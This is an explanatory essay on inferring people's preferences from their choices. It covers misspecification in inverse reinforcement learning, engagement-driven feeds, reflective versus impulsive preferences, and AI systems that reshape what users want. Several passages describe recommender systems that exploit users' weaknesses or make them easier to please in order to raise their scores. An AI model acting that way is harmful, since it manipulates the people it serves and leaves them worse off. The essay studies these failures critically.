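Employees who have to enrol themselves in a retirement savings plan often do so late. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation among these employees rising from about 25% after one month to 55% after two months and 80% after 20 months. An observer who assumed that the first month's choices reflected what employees wanted would have concluded that three quarters of them didn't want to save.

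Madrian and Shea attribute the default's effect partly to inertia and partly to employees treating it as investment advice. Only inertia explains the employee who never thought about her pension. An employee who follows the default because she thinks the company knows best has made a decision, based on a belief that may be false. An observer who replaced noisy rationality with a model of inattention would still be wrong about this second employee.

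Later work suggests that automatic enrolment has a much smaller effect on saving than on enrolment. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tracked nine 401(k) plans over a longer period. Employees often change jobs, sometimes before they have earned the right to keep all of the employer's contributions, and withdraw a large share of their balances when they leave. Many also opt out of automatic escalation, which raises the contribution rate over time. Choi and colleagues estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6% of income.

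The estimate depends heavily on what the researchers assume about employees. *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, the Center for Retirement Research's summary of the study, reports the gap in saving between employees hired before and after the change. At firms that introduced automatic enrolment first and escalation later, the gap falls from 1.8% of income to 0.3% when the calculation uses people's actual behaviour instead of optimistic assumptions. At firms that introduced both together, it falls from 3.5% to 0.8%.

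So an observer shouldn't treat saving by default as evidence of a preference for saving either. Opting out of escalation is better evidence of a preference because it requires a decision. A withdrawal also requires a decision, but it could reflect a lasting preference for cash, a temptation or an unpaid bill.

More generally, the observer can be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who can't evaluate the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's best possible response for the worst, and its estimate of their preferences shifts strongly towards the opposite of what they want. But Freedman and colleagues also find that some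 mistakes about the options do less damage than others, so a designer who can't avoid mistakes might choose the safer ones.

### Which errors are harmless

Misspecification is any mismatch between the assumed choice model and how the person chooses. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when an IRL method is robust to it. Suppose the observer has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce the person's behaviour under the assumed model. The method is robust to a particular mismatch if every reward function it could find is equivalent to the true one.

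Two reward functions can be called equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Under the stricter definition, an AI that can't achieve the best policy can still compare the others correctly.

Noisy rationality meets the stricter standard when β is wrong, but not when anything else is. A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, so their ranking doesn't change. This result requires unlimited data and a single β for every situation, so it doesn't apply to annotators who spot typos more easily than dangerous doses.

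The looser standard allows many more errors in the assumed model. An observer who assumes noisy rationality still finds the best policy if, in each situation, the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This holds even if β differs between situations. The inattentive employee fails this condition because she prefers saving but usually doesn't save, so the observer gets her preference backwards.

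This guarantee is of limited use because, when the condition holds, an observer can find the best policy by counting which action the person takes most often in each situation, without inferring any rewards. Rewards are worth inferring because an AI might use them in new situations. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred rewards will be usable if the consequences of actions change, even when the model is correct.

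A method that assumes perfect rationality isn't robust to any error under either standard. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about the effects of actions. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct answer, but left the question open.

### How wrong the answer can be

Two years later they returned to the problem with a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. Subtracting one function's values from the other's doesn't show how much the preferences differ. A diner who values curry 0.001 above steak has the opposite preference to one who values it 0.001 below, although the numbers hardly differ. The numbers can also differ greatly when the ranking is the same, as when one diner values curry one unit above steak and another values it a thousand units above.

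Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore calculate the distance in three steps.

1. Remove everything from each reward function that has no effect on the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping.
2. Scale both to the same size.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between them.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For a diner who values curry at 3, steak at 2 and fish at 1, swapping the values of curry and steak gives a distance of 0.5. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on regret, which here is the true reward lost when an AI changes to a policy that is better under the inferred rewards. If the distance is small, any such change can lose only a little, but if it is large, at least one would lose a lot.

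Their main result is that a very small misspecification can produce a very large error. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, or the observer is wrong about what actions lead to, no method based on the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

Suppose a worker with β = 1 signs up for an evening course 73% of the time, so the course is worth one unit more to her than staying at home. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90, but hers is 0.95. Under the observer's assumption, the course might cost her 8 units now and bring her 10 later, since −8 + 0.90 × 10 = 1. It might equally bring her 91 now and cost her 100 later, since 91 − 0.90 × 100 = 1. With her real discount factor, the first explanation makes the course worth 1.5 units and the second makes it worth −4. An observer who had settled on the second would then conclude that she doesn't want the course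 she usually takes.

The second explanation needs enormous rewards that almost cancel out, and these must be larger the closer the two discount factors are. If the observer knew that every reward was between -10 and 10, changing the factor from 0.90 to 0.95 could change the value of the course by at most half a unit. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward function.

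A slippery floor illustrates false beliefs about the world. A walker thinks that if she steps right, she is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. In one case, she gains 1 unit from any of these moves. In another, she loses 1 unit by moving straight right and gains 2 from either diagonal, which also averages 1. In both cases, the signs are reversed for moves to the left. She therefore walks right in both, and an observer who thinks the floor is dry will infer that she likes moving right. But in the second case she would go left on a dry floor, because moving straight left gains her 1 unit.

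Skalse and Abate also consider errors in the predicted behaviour. In noisy rationality, and in any other model where a small change in rewards causes only a small change in behaviour, an arbitrarily small error of this kind can put the inferred rewards almost the maximum distance from the true ones. At β = 1, the diner who values curry 0.001 above steak orders curry 50.025% of the time, and the one who values it 0.001 below orders it 49.975% of the time. A tiny error is enough to confuse the two, but it does little harm because neither diner cares much which dish she gets. The distance doesn't reflect this because it scales weak and strong preferences to the same size.

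All these results describe the worst case, because a method fails the definition if the observer could confuse a single pair of reward functions, even if the method would work for nearly everyone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis and again finds that a wide class of choice models aren't robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions lead to.

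### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they first proved a negative result. When actions vary continuously, it is always possible to construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model, but whose true rewards are very far from the inferred ones.

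Suppose a woman sets her heating to 20.3714 degrees. People who like 20 degrees choose settings that follow a bell curve around 20, with a typical spread of one degree, so they choose this setting, to the nearest ten-thousandth of a degree, about 0.004% of the time. Suppose also that people who like 25 degrees have a habit of choosing exactly this setting 0.1% of the time. The habit barely changes their overall behaviour, but it makes them about 27 times as likely as people who like 20 degrees to choose this setting. An observer who doesn't know about the habit will be almost certain that the woman likes 20 degrees.

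Hong and colleagues point out that such a case is unlikely in practice because the habit has to match the data exactly. They then prove that the damage stays in proportion under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, a higher reward for an option must never make the person less likely to choose it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has got better. Under this condition,

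average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the choice model

where c measures how sharply the probability of the behaviour falls as the rewards move away from those that fit it best. The error in the choice model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If behaviour distinguishes clearly between reward functions, c is large and a wrong model does less damage.

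The observer can't measure this model error by checking how well the model fits the data, because noisy rationality fits the saving record perfectly with a preference of −1.39. The error is the gap between what the employee does and what the model predicts for someone with her real preferences. The model predicts that such a person saves in 80% of months, but she saves in 20%, a divergence of 0.83. The observer can't calculate this divergence without knowing her real preferences.

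Hong and colleagues also show that when a person discounts too steeply or misunderstands what their actions do, the model error has an upper limit proportional to the size of the mistake. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, because Hong and colleagues assume that rewards have a known maximum size and that exactly one reward function fits best. These assumptions exclude the worker's 91 units now and −100 later. The guarantee can be too loose to use. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, the limit on the divergence is 40. For that limit to fall below the 0.83 of the saving example, the two factors would have to be about 0.900 and 0.902.

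Their experiments found smaller errors than the guarantee allows. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could head past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and the observer had to infer how much the goal was worth. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. The inferred rewards were only slightly wrong when the observer's model of the person was only slightly wrong.

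In the video game Lunar Lander, the observer inferred where the player wanted to land. Simulated players misjudged the strength of their engines or hadn't finished learning, with similar results. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off to one side. An observer who assumed near-perfect play made the largest error, and the error shrank steadily as the researchers mixed more of the real players' behaviour into the observer's model.

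In each of these tests the observer had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, which left little room for large rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate add that Hong and colleagues measure error by the difference between the inferred and true numbers, which can be small even when two reward functions rank everything in opposite orders. They also object that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it doesn't.

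### What a known bias can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows the bias.

In one grid world, a walker can reach a large reward by a detour round a hole, or take a smaller reward nearby. A rational walker makes the detour whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted walker takes the smaller reward when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth nothing, so only her behaviour shows whether she values it.

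The researchers simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including random errors, optimism, short-sightedness and overconfidence about controlling events. In each of 20 small random environments, an observer had to pick the person's reward function from 64 candidates. With 30 observed steps, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses made behaviour reveal more about the reward function, at some strength, than perfectly rational behaviour did. Optimistic behaviour revealed the most. At other strengths, especially extreme ones, many of the same biases made inference harder.

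The same effect appeared in a driving simulator, where drivers differed in how much they cared about speed. The table shows the typical probability that the observer gave to the driver's true reward function, out of four possibilities.

| How far ahead the driver planned | Probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars, however much they cared about speed, so the observer did no better than guessing at how much each driver cared about it. Among drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake.

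The advantage disappears if the observer treats the bias as noise. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume noisy rationality, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Likewise, an observer who starts at 50–50 about the saving employee can become nearly certain of the wrong answer after looking at her record.

In many of the simulations, the observer needed to know only the kind of bias, not its strength. When a person planned only a few steps ahead, an observer who modelled this short-sightedness as steep discounting still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. The simulations leave less room for Skalse and Abate's worst cases, since each of the three unknown rewards in the random environments had only four possible values. Chan and colleagues warn that although an approximate model may beat noisy rationality, the observer needs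 a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

The researchers simulated all the people in this study because they had no independent way to find out what real people wanted. For the same reason, the results can't show which biases to assume about any particular person. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, which is one way to find out, but their method also needs assumptions.

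### Predicting with a wrong reward and acting on it

The observer overlooked the saving employee's inattention and made up for it by assuming she dislikes saving. These two errors cancel out, so the wrong reward function predicts her behaviour perfectly. A company that only wanted to forecast her contributions under the current rule would never notice the errors. But an assistant that acts for her uses the reward function without the choice model, so the errors no longer cancel. It would stop her saving altogether, even though she wants to save every month.

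When an AI acts, it also faces options outside the choices it has observed. Suppose the value to the employee of saving s% of her income is 2s − 0.1s², which is highest at 10% and then falls because she also has to pay the rent. The observer has seen her choose only between rates of 2%, 4% and 6%, and fits a straight line through the values at 2% and 6%. At β = 1, the line predicts the probability of each of her choices between these rates to within four percentage points. But if the AI uses the line to set the rate itself, it picks the highest rate it is allowed, because the line keeps rising.

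| Highest rate allowed | Value the AI expects | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 12% | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| 20% | 25.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 61.2 | −150 |

The AI helps her when given a little more freedom but does great harm when given much more, even though its estimate of her preferences stays the same. Hong and colleagues compared rewards instead of outcomes for a similar reason. Some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards, so nobody can say how badly an AI might perform at worst without knowing where it will act.

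Optimising can go wrong even if the AI's errors are random and average zero, because the AI picks the option that looks best, which is often one it has overrated. Suppose 1,000 options have true values that follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one unit, and the AI's errors follow the same curve. On average, the option with the highest estimate will have an estimated value of about 4.6 units but a true value of about 2.3.

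If the objective is wrong, better predictions can make outcomes worse for users. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulated video service, one system was designed to get users to finish videos. It started with information about what they liked but not about which tricks worked on them, and at first it served them better than the other systems with the same goal. As it learned their weaknesses from what they watched, it got more of them to finish videos, but they ended up worse off.

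Gorman and Armstrong also describe a real experiment in which researchers compared what people clicked with how they rated the results. Some of the clicks came from people who couldn't find what they were looking for. Even if a model can predict those clicks perfectly, a system that tries to get more of them will make the information harder to find.

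## Which preferences count when choices and long-run preferences disagree?

A woman who means to be asleep by eleven opens a video app at half past ten and closes it at one. In the morning she says she wishes she had gone to bed. Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which of their simulated viewers' traits were weaknesses, but nobody has done that for her. An AI that serves her has to decide how much weight to give her choice to keep watching and how much to give her regret.

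Most social media feeds give nearly all the weight to behaviour. A ranking algorithm predicts which posts each user will click, like, share or linger on, and puts those first. Platforms call these reactions engagement. Using engagement as a guide to what people want relies on the same assumption as revealed preference.

### How more use can go with less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl because the guest obviously likes chips, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

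One model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and decides whether to open the app.

1. While the reflective self is interested, each video is worth v to it on average. Each video also costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
2. After each video, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it.
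3. With probability p, a video appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
4. The user leaves when the reflective self has had enough and the latest video doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

On average, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants to watch and another p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. This gives

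videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self never opens the app if the net benefit would be negative. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants to watch five videos.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its videos more moreish, she watches more and benefits less. At 0.95, a visit would leave her nine units worse off, so she deletes the app. A platform that tracked only viewing figures would see her viewing rise steadily and then suddenly stop.

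The platform could also have got her to watch nine videos by making them interesting for longer. If q rises to 0.89 and p is zero, she watches nine videos and gains 18 units instead of 6. Her session is the same length in both cases, so the platform can't use its length to tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes entirely from misreading behaviour. A platform that earns money from advertising has another reason to keep her watching.

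Moreish content can be good for her. Suppose the more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, so that v is 3 + 5p. Raising p from 0 to 0.8 then raises her benefit from 10 to 26. But if the platform keeps raising p as long as she watches more, it will stop at about 0.97, where she watches 39 videos and gains nothing. Engagement is a good guide to her benefit up to some value of p, but viewing figures don't show what that value is.

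Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out. The platform could ask people how satisfied they were after each session, then check whether they were more or less satisfied after longer ones. It could also ask how long they had wanted to stay. The woman in the third row wanted to watch five videos and watched nine. Reducing the gap between intended and actual use isn't a sensible goal in itself, because the gap is also zero for someone who never opens the app.

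Evidence from YouTube fits the model. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of how platforms test their products, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. We would expect this if the change shortened some sessions but made people more willing to come back, although watch time doesn't measure whether they were better off.

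The model also relies on the normative assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues state openly, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. In the third row of the table, the four extra videos leave her four units worse off because they count as worthless. If they made her laugh, and we valued the laughter at 1.5 units a video, they would leave her two units better off. We can't use the equations to decide whether to count the laughter.

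### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They used the second set as the baseline because it reflects people's choices of whom to follow.

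Each participant saw both sets mixed in random order. For every tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the other political side, and how it made them feel about each side. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the baseline, in standard deviations.

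| What participants rated | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

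If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm's selection was angrier than a random baseline tweet about 63% of the time. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Yet participants only slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the baseline's.

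Milli and colleagues then took the same tweets, about twenty per person, and built a third timeline from the ten that each person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those the algorithm chose. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the person's political opponents and tweets that attacked the person's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's timeline.

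So people's considered answers are not necessarily more generous than their impulses. Milli and colleagues contrast this result with a study of Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced the bias towards people of the user's own race or religion. They suggest that political bias may be partly deliberate. If so, an AI that served reflective preferences would have to serve this bias too, unless it followed some standard that the user hadn't chosen. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility to political opponents fell sharply without any increase in content from the reader's own side.

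Nobody used the third timeline, and the pool was only twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. People might welcome civil posts from political opponents if there were any to choose from. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gives this idea some support. Young adults arranged news feeds to their liking, and their feeds were further from an engagement-maximising order than a random order was. Even so, the feeds contained a similar amount of news from across the political divide.

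The kind of behaviour an algorithm learns from also matters. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X how important they considered 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and independence. They used a language model to label the values expressed by posts in the users' feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

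People's likes and reposts also matched their values. Their replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, apparently because people reply to posts to argue with them. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the algorithm counts angry replies as signs of interest, it will show people more posts that anger them. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagements, though, and Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test this explanation causally.

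This is misspecification, since the algorithm's implicit choice model misrepresents why people reply. A better model could correct it without deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences should count. The woman who stayed up until one is a harder case, because at midnight she did want the next video.

### Feeds that follow people's reflective judgments

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) compared two recommendation systems in an experiment with 6,488 people. One based its recommendations on what people actually preferred, and the other on what they ideally wanted to prefer. The second system got somewhat fewer clicks, but its users felt better off and were more likely to think they had spent their time well.

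Doing this on a real platform is difficult because people rarely say what they think of a recommendation. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those prompts, so the company receives less than one answer per 10,000 views. The engineers keep these answers in a separate part of the ranking model so that the far more numerous clicks and watch times can't outweigh them. In Kuaishou's own live tests, the system improved the company's measures of satisfaction.

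Those measures may not capture reflective preferences. The question can appear after seven seconds of viewing, when the user is probably still acting on impulse. Li and colleagues checked that the answers were valid by showing that satisfied users also engaged more than average with the video. But if the answers captured regret about time spent, they would sometimes diverge from engagement, and this check would make them look less valid.

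In *Compass* (unrelated to the ComPASS test of AI companions), Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to get closer to a considered judgment with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension suggests adding "video games" to a list of things to avoid. It also asks about borderline videos and periodically summarises what the person has been watching. Since YouTube's algorithm learns from behaviour, the extension then simulates the viewing habits of someone with the preferences on the list. It also adds and removes videos directly.

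Fifteen people took part for ten days. Some used a version that could do the same realignment but only when they started it, which they did fewer than two times each on average. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49% of the feed with the full extension and 20% without it. Users of the full version revised their lists 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. People apparently need reminders to act on their reflective preferences, although the group was too small to show whether the better-matched feed improved anyone's life.

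A much larger field test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), compared five alternative rankings with the ordinary feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit among 9,386 people who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. Its aim was to reduce political polarisation without losing engagement. Some users may share that aim, but it concerns the good of society, and a feed could achieve it while giving users less of what they would choose on reflection.

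### The smoker who says she wants to quit

These tests assume that a reflective judgment is better evidence than a click, which isn't always true. Evans and colleagues included temptation in their method because of the case of a woman who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. Suppose she has an AI assistant that does her shopping. On Sunday morning she tells it to buy nicotine gum and no cigarettes. On Friday night, after two drinks, she tells it to order a packet of cigarettes.

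Many behavioural economists would try to work out which choice she made under better conditions. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), John Beshears and colleagues distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's behaviour from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They say the two are likely to differ when people choose passively, the decision is complex, people have little experience of the options, someone is marketing to them, or the costs and benefits arrive at different times.

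The list gives mixed results for the smoker. Companies have advertised cigarettes heavily, and the illness comes decades after the pleasure. Both suggest that her smoking is a mistake. But she has also smoked for twenty years and buys each packet deliberately. By those standards, her Friday order is a better guide to what she wants than her idea of life without cigarettes, because she has never lived that way as an adult.

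The list works better for choices that people have hardly thought about. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a large experiment on Facebook in which a simple interface prompted people to actively choose which news outlets to follow. They switched to less politically slanted outlets, and the change lasted. When the prompt was combined with information, they also chose substantially more reliable outlets. The interventions brought people's selections closer to their stated preferences. Many of them had apparently never made a deliberate choice about the outlets they followed before, so there was little reason to treat their old selection as what they wanted.

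Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), try to avoid any claims about hidden preferences. They count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This must hold across all the conditions the analyst accepts as relevant, such as different times of day or ways of presenting the options. If choices conflict, the analyst either leaves the two options unranked or finds a reason to discard some of the choices.

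| Choices that count | Ranking for the smoker |
|---|---|
| Sunday and Friday | None |
| Sunday only | Not smoking is better |
| Friday only | Smoking is better |

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if there were evidence that the person had misperceived the situation or failed to use information they had. This rule is easy to apply to the family that overlooked the price of ink, but harder to apply to the smoker, who knows the risks on both days. One could argue that the smell of smoke on Friday makes her overestimate how much she will enjoy the cigarette, or that on Sunday, with no craving, she underestimates how miserable she will be without it. Evidence about her brain might support either claim or both, and if both choices involve a misjudgment, the rule discards both.

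### Whether there is a true preference underneath

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenge the idea that an analyst can remove the errors from people's choices and find consistent preferences underneath. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argue that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. In this model, the shell distorts what the inner agent wants, and the economist's job is to recover the undistorted preferences. They object that psychology provides no evidence of such an agent, so its consistent preferences are an assumption.

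Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, fruit or cake. Nobody has deceived her about either one, and she hasn't made a logical error. Even with more information, attention or willpower, she might not know which to take. If she prefers one only because it caught her eye, she may have no preference once the display's influence is removed.

The smoker might be in a similar position. An economist could set aside the craving, the smell, the company of other smokers and the fright the doctor gave her last week. But these are most of what makes a cigarette attractive or repellent to her, and an inner agent unaffected by them might have no view about smoking. If so, she has no true preference for an assistant to find.

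Defenders of purification can point to cases where it clearly works. If the family is shown the three-year cost of the two printers, they will say at once that they bought the wrong one. They had an aim but overlooked a fact they needed to achieve it. The dispute is therefore easiest to settle one kind of error at a time. When people choose badly because of a false belief or an oversight, they usually still have an aim that the observer can recover. It is much less clear that they do when their choice is swayed by temptation or by the order of dishes on a counter.

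Sugden instead judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they want at the time. On this view, the assistant should buy gum on Sunday and cigarettes on Friday. That respects both choices, but it fails her if she says on Sunday, "Don't buy me cigarettes on Friday, even if I ask." The assistant then has to take sides, because refusing to buy the cigarettes on Friday takes an opportunity away from her, and buying them makes her Sunday request pointless.

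### What she would want if informed and reflective

Some philosophers and economists give priority to the preferences a person would have under better conditions. The economist John Harsanyi defined someone's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. On this view, what a smoker wants when she is calm and has thought about her health counts for more than what she wants on Friday night, and the assistant should probably help her quit.

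However, an ideally informed person may be too different from her to share her interests. The informed person might lose interest in her ordinary pleasures, or know so much about illness that everything frightened her. The philosopher Peter Railton's version is based on what the informed person would want for her as she actually is, including her addiction. The informed person might advise her to cut down gradually and to wait until her exams are over, although someone without a craving would not need this advice.

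Nobody can observe the informed person, so an AI would have to predict her judgment. The usual evidence is what the real person says when she is calm, which can be misleading. She may tell her doctor that she wants to quit smoking because that is what people tell doctors, or because she decided years ago that smoking was worth a shorter life and is tired of defending the decision. Milli and colleagues mention the same problem with surveys, where people may give the answer they think the researcher expects.

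Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of smokers like her would want to quit on reflection, and that 95% of those smokers say they want to quit, as do half of the others. After she says she wants to quit, the probability that she would want to on reflection is 0.57/0.77, or 74%, which is only 14 percentage points higher than before.

A costly commitment would be better evidence. Suppose the assistant offers to hold $200 of her money for six months and give it away if she smokes, and that 30% of smokers who really want to quit would accept, compared with 2% of those who only say they do. If she accepts, the probability that she really wants to quit rises to 98%. If she refuses, it falls only to 67%, because most people who want to quit would refuse too. These numbers assume that people stake money on what they want on reflection, which may not be true of someone who signs in a panic after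 a funeral.

Her smoking is weak evidence by comparison, because addicted people smoke whether or not they want to quit. For someone who isn't addicted, behaviour can be a better guide than what they say they want. A man may say he wants more opera in his feed because he likes to see himself as an opera lover, then skip every aria for a year. He probably skips them because he doesn't much want to hear opera, not because he lacks willpower.

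### Values and reasons instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are a poor target for AI, contrary to what most of these positions assume. They say preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their values and their reasons for acting, often at the moment of choice and differently in different contexts. A reward function records the resulting preferences but not the reasons behind them.

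Knowing the reasons behind people's preferences can help an AI predict their choices and give them useful advice. Suppose two diners always order the vegetarian dish, but one objects to killing animals and the other dislikes the taste of meat. The same reward function would fit both diners' orders. If the restaurant adds meat grown from cells without slaughter, the first diner may try it and the second won't. An AI that knew their reasons could predict this difference. An assistant that knows the smoker wants to quit because of her son's asthma can also suggest smoking outdoors, which would be useless if she were worried about her own lungs.

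Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. A consistent wish to humiliate other people meets all its requirements. They propose that an AI should follow standards appropriate to its role, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, as a doctor aims to be a good doctor. For the smoker, that might mean helping her quit when she asks, never hiding her cigarettes, and never promoting a brand to her.

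A defender of preferences could reply that a broad enough definition already includes all this. Russell defines a preference as a ranking of whole future lives, and a person can rank lives by how honest or kind they are. The objection would then apply to the simple reward functions that researchers fit to clicks, not to preferences in general. But preferences defined this broadly are much harder to infer, because nobody has ever chosen between two whole lives.

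Even under role standards, a good assistant has to infer whether the smoker means what she says on Sunday. People also disagree about how much a good assistant should interfere, and it is hard to see how they could negotiate an answer without relying on their preferences about assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept preference learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another on a single scale. These may well include choosing a route home, but not running someone's life.

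### When the AI changes what people want

The smoker's craving is partly the result of her earlier cigarettes. Economic models of addiction include this effect, but Kleinberg and colleagues leave it out, so their user has the same two selves after a year of videos as on the first day, whereas real users may change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so the result may depend on the platform.

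If a feed can change what people want, an AI can raise its score either by finding things people like or by making people easier to please. Russell similarly argues in *Human Compatible* that algorithms that maximise clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable. The algorithm needn't understand or intend this, because training favours whatever gets a higher score.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the problem using a version of a Markov decision process in which the person's reward function can change over time and the AI's actions can influence the change. The same event can therefore be good by the person's reward function today and bad by the one they have next year.

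Suppose a viewer gets 0.6 units of enjoyment a day from documentaries and 0.1 from celebrity gossip. If an AI shows her only gossip for ten days, her tastes change, so that she gets 0.9 a day from gossip and would get only 0.2 from documentaries. The AI is planning 100 days of viewing, which can be all documentaries or all gossip.

| How the AI scores the 100 days | Documentaries | Gossip |
|---|---|---|
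| By her enjoyment on each day | 60 | 82 |
| By the tastes she starts with | 60 | 10 |
| By the tastes she ends with | 60 | 90 |

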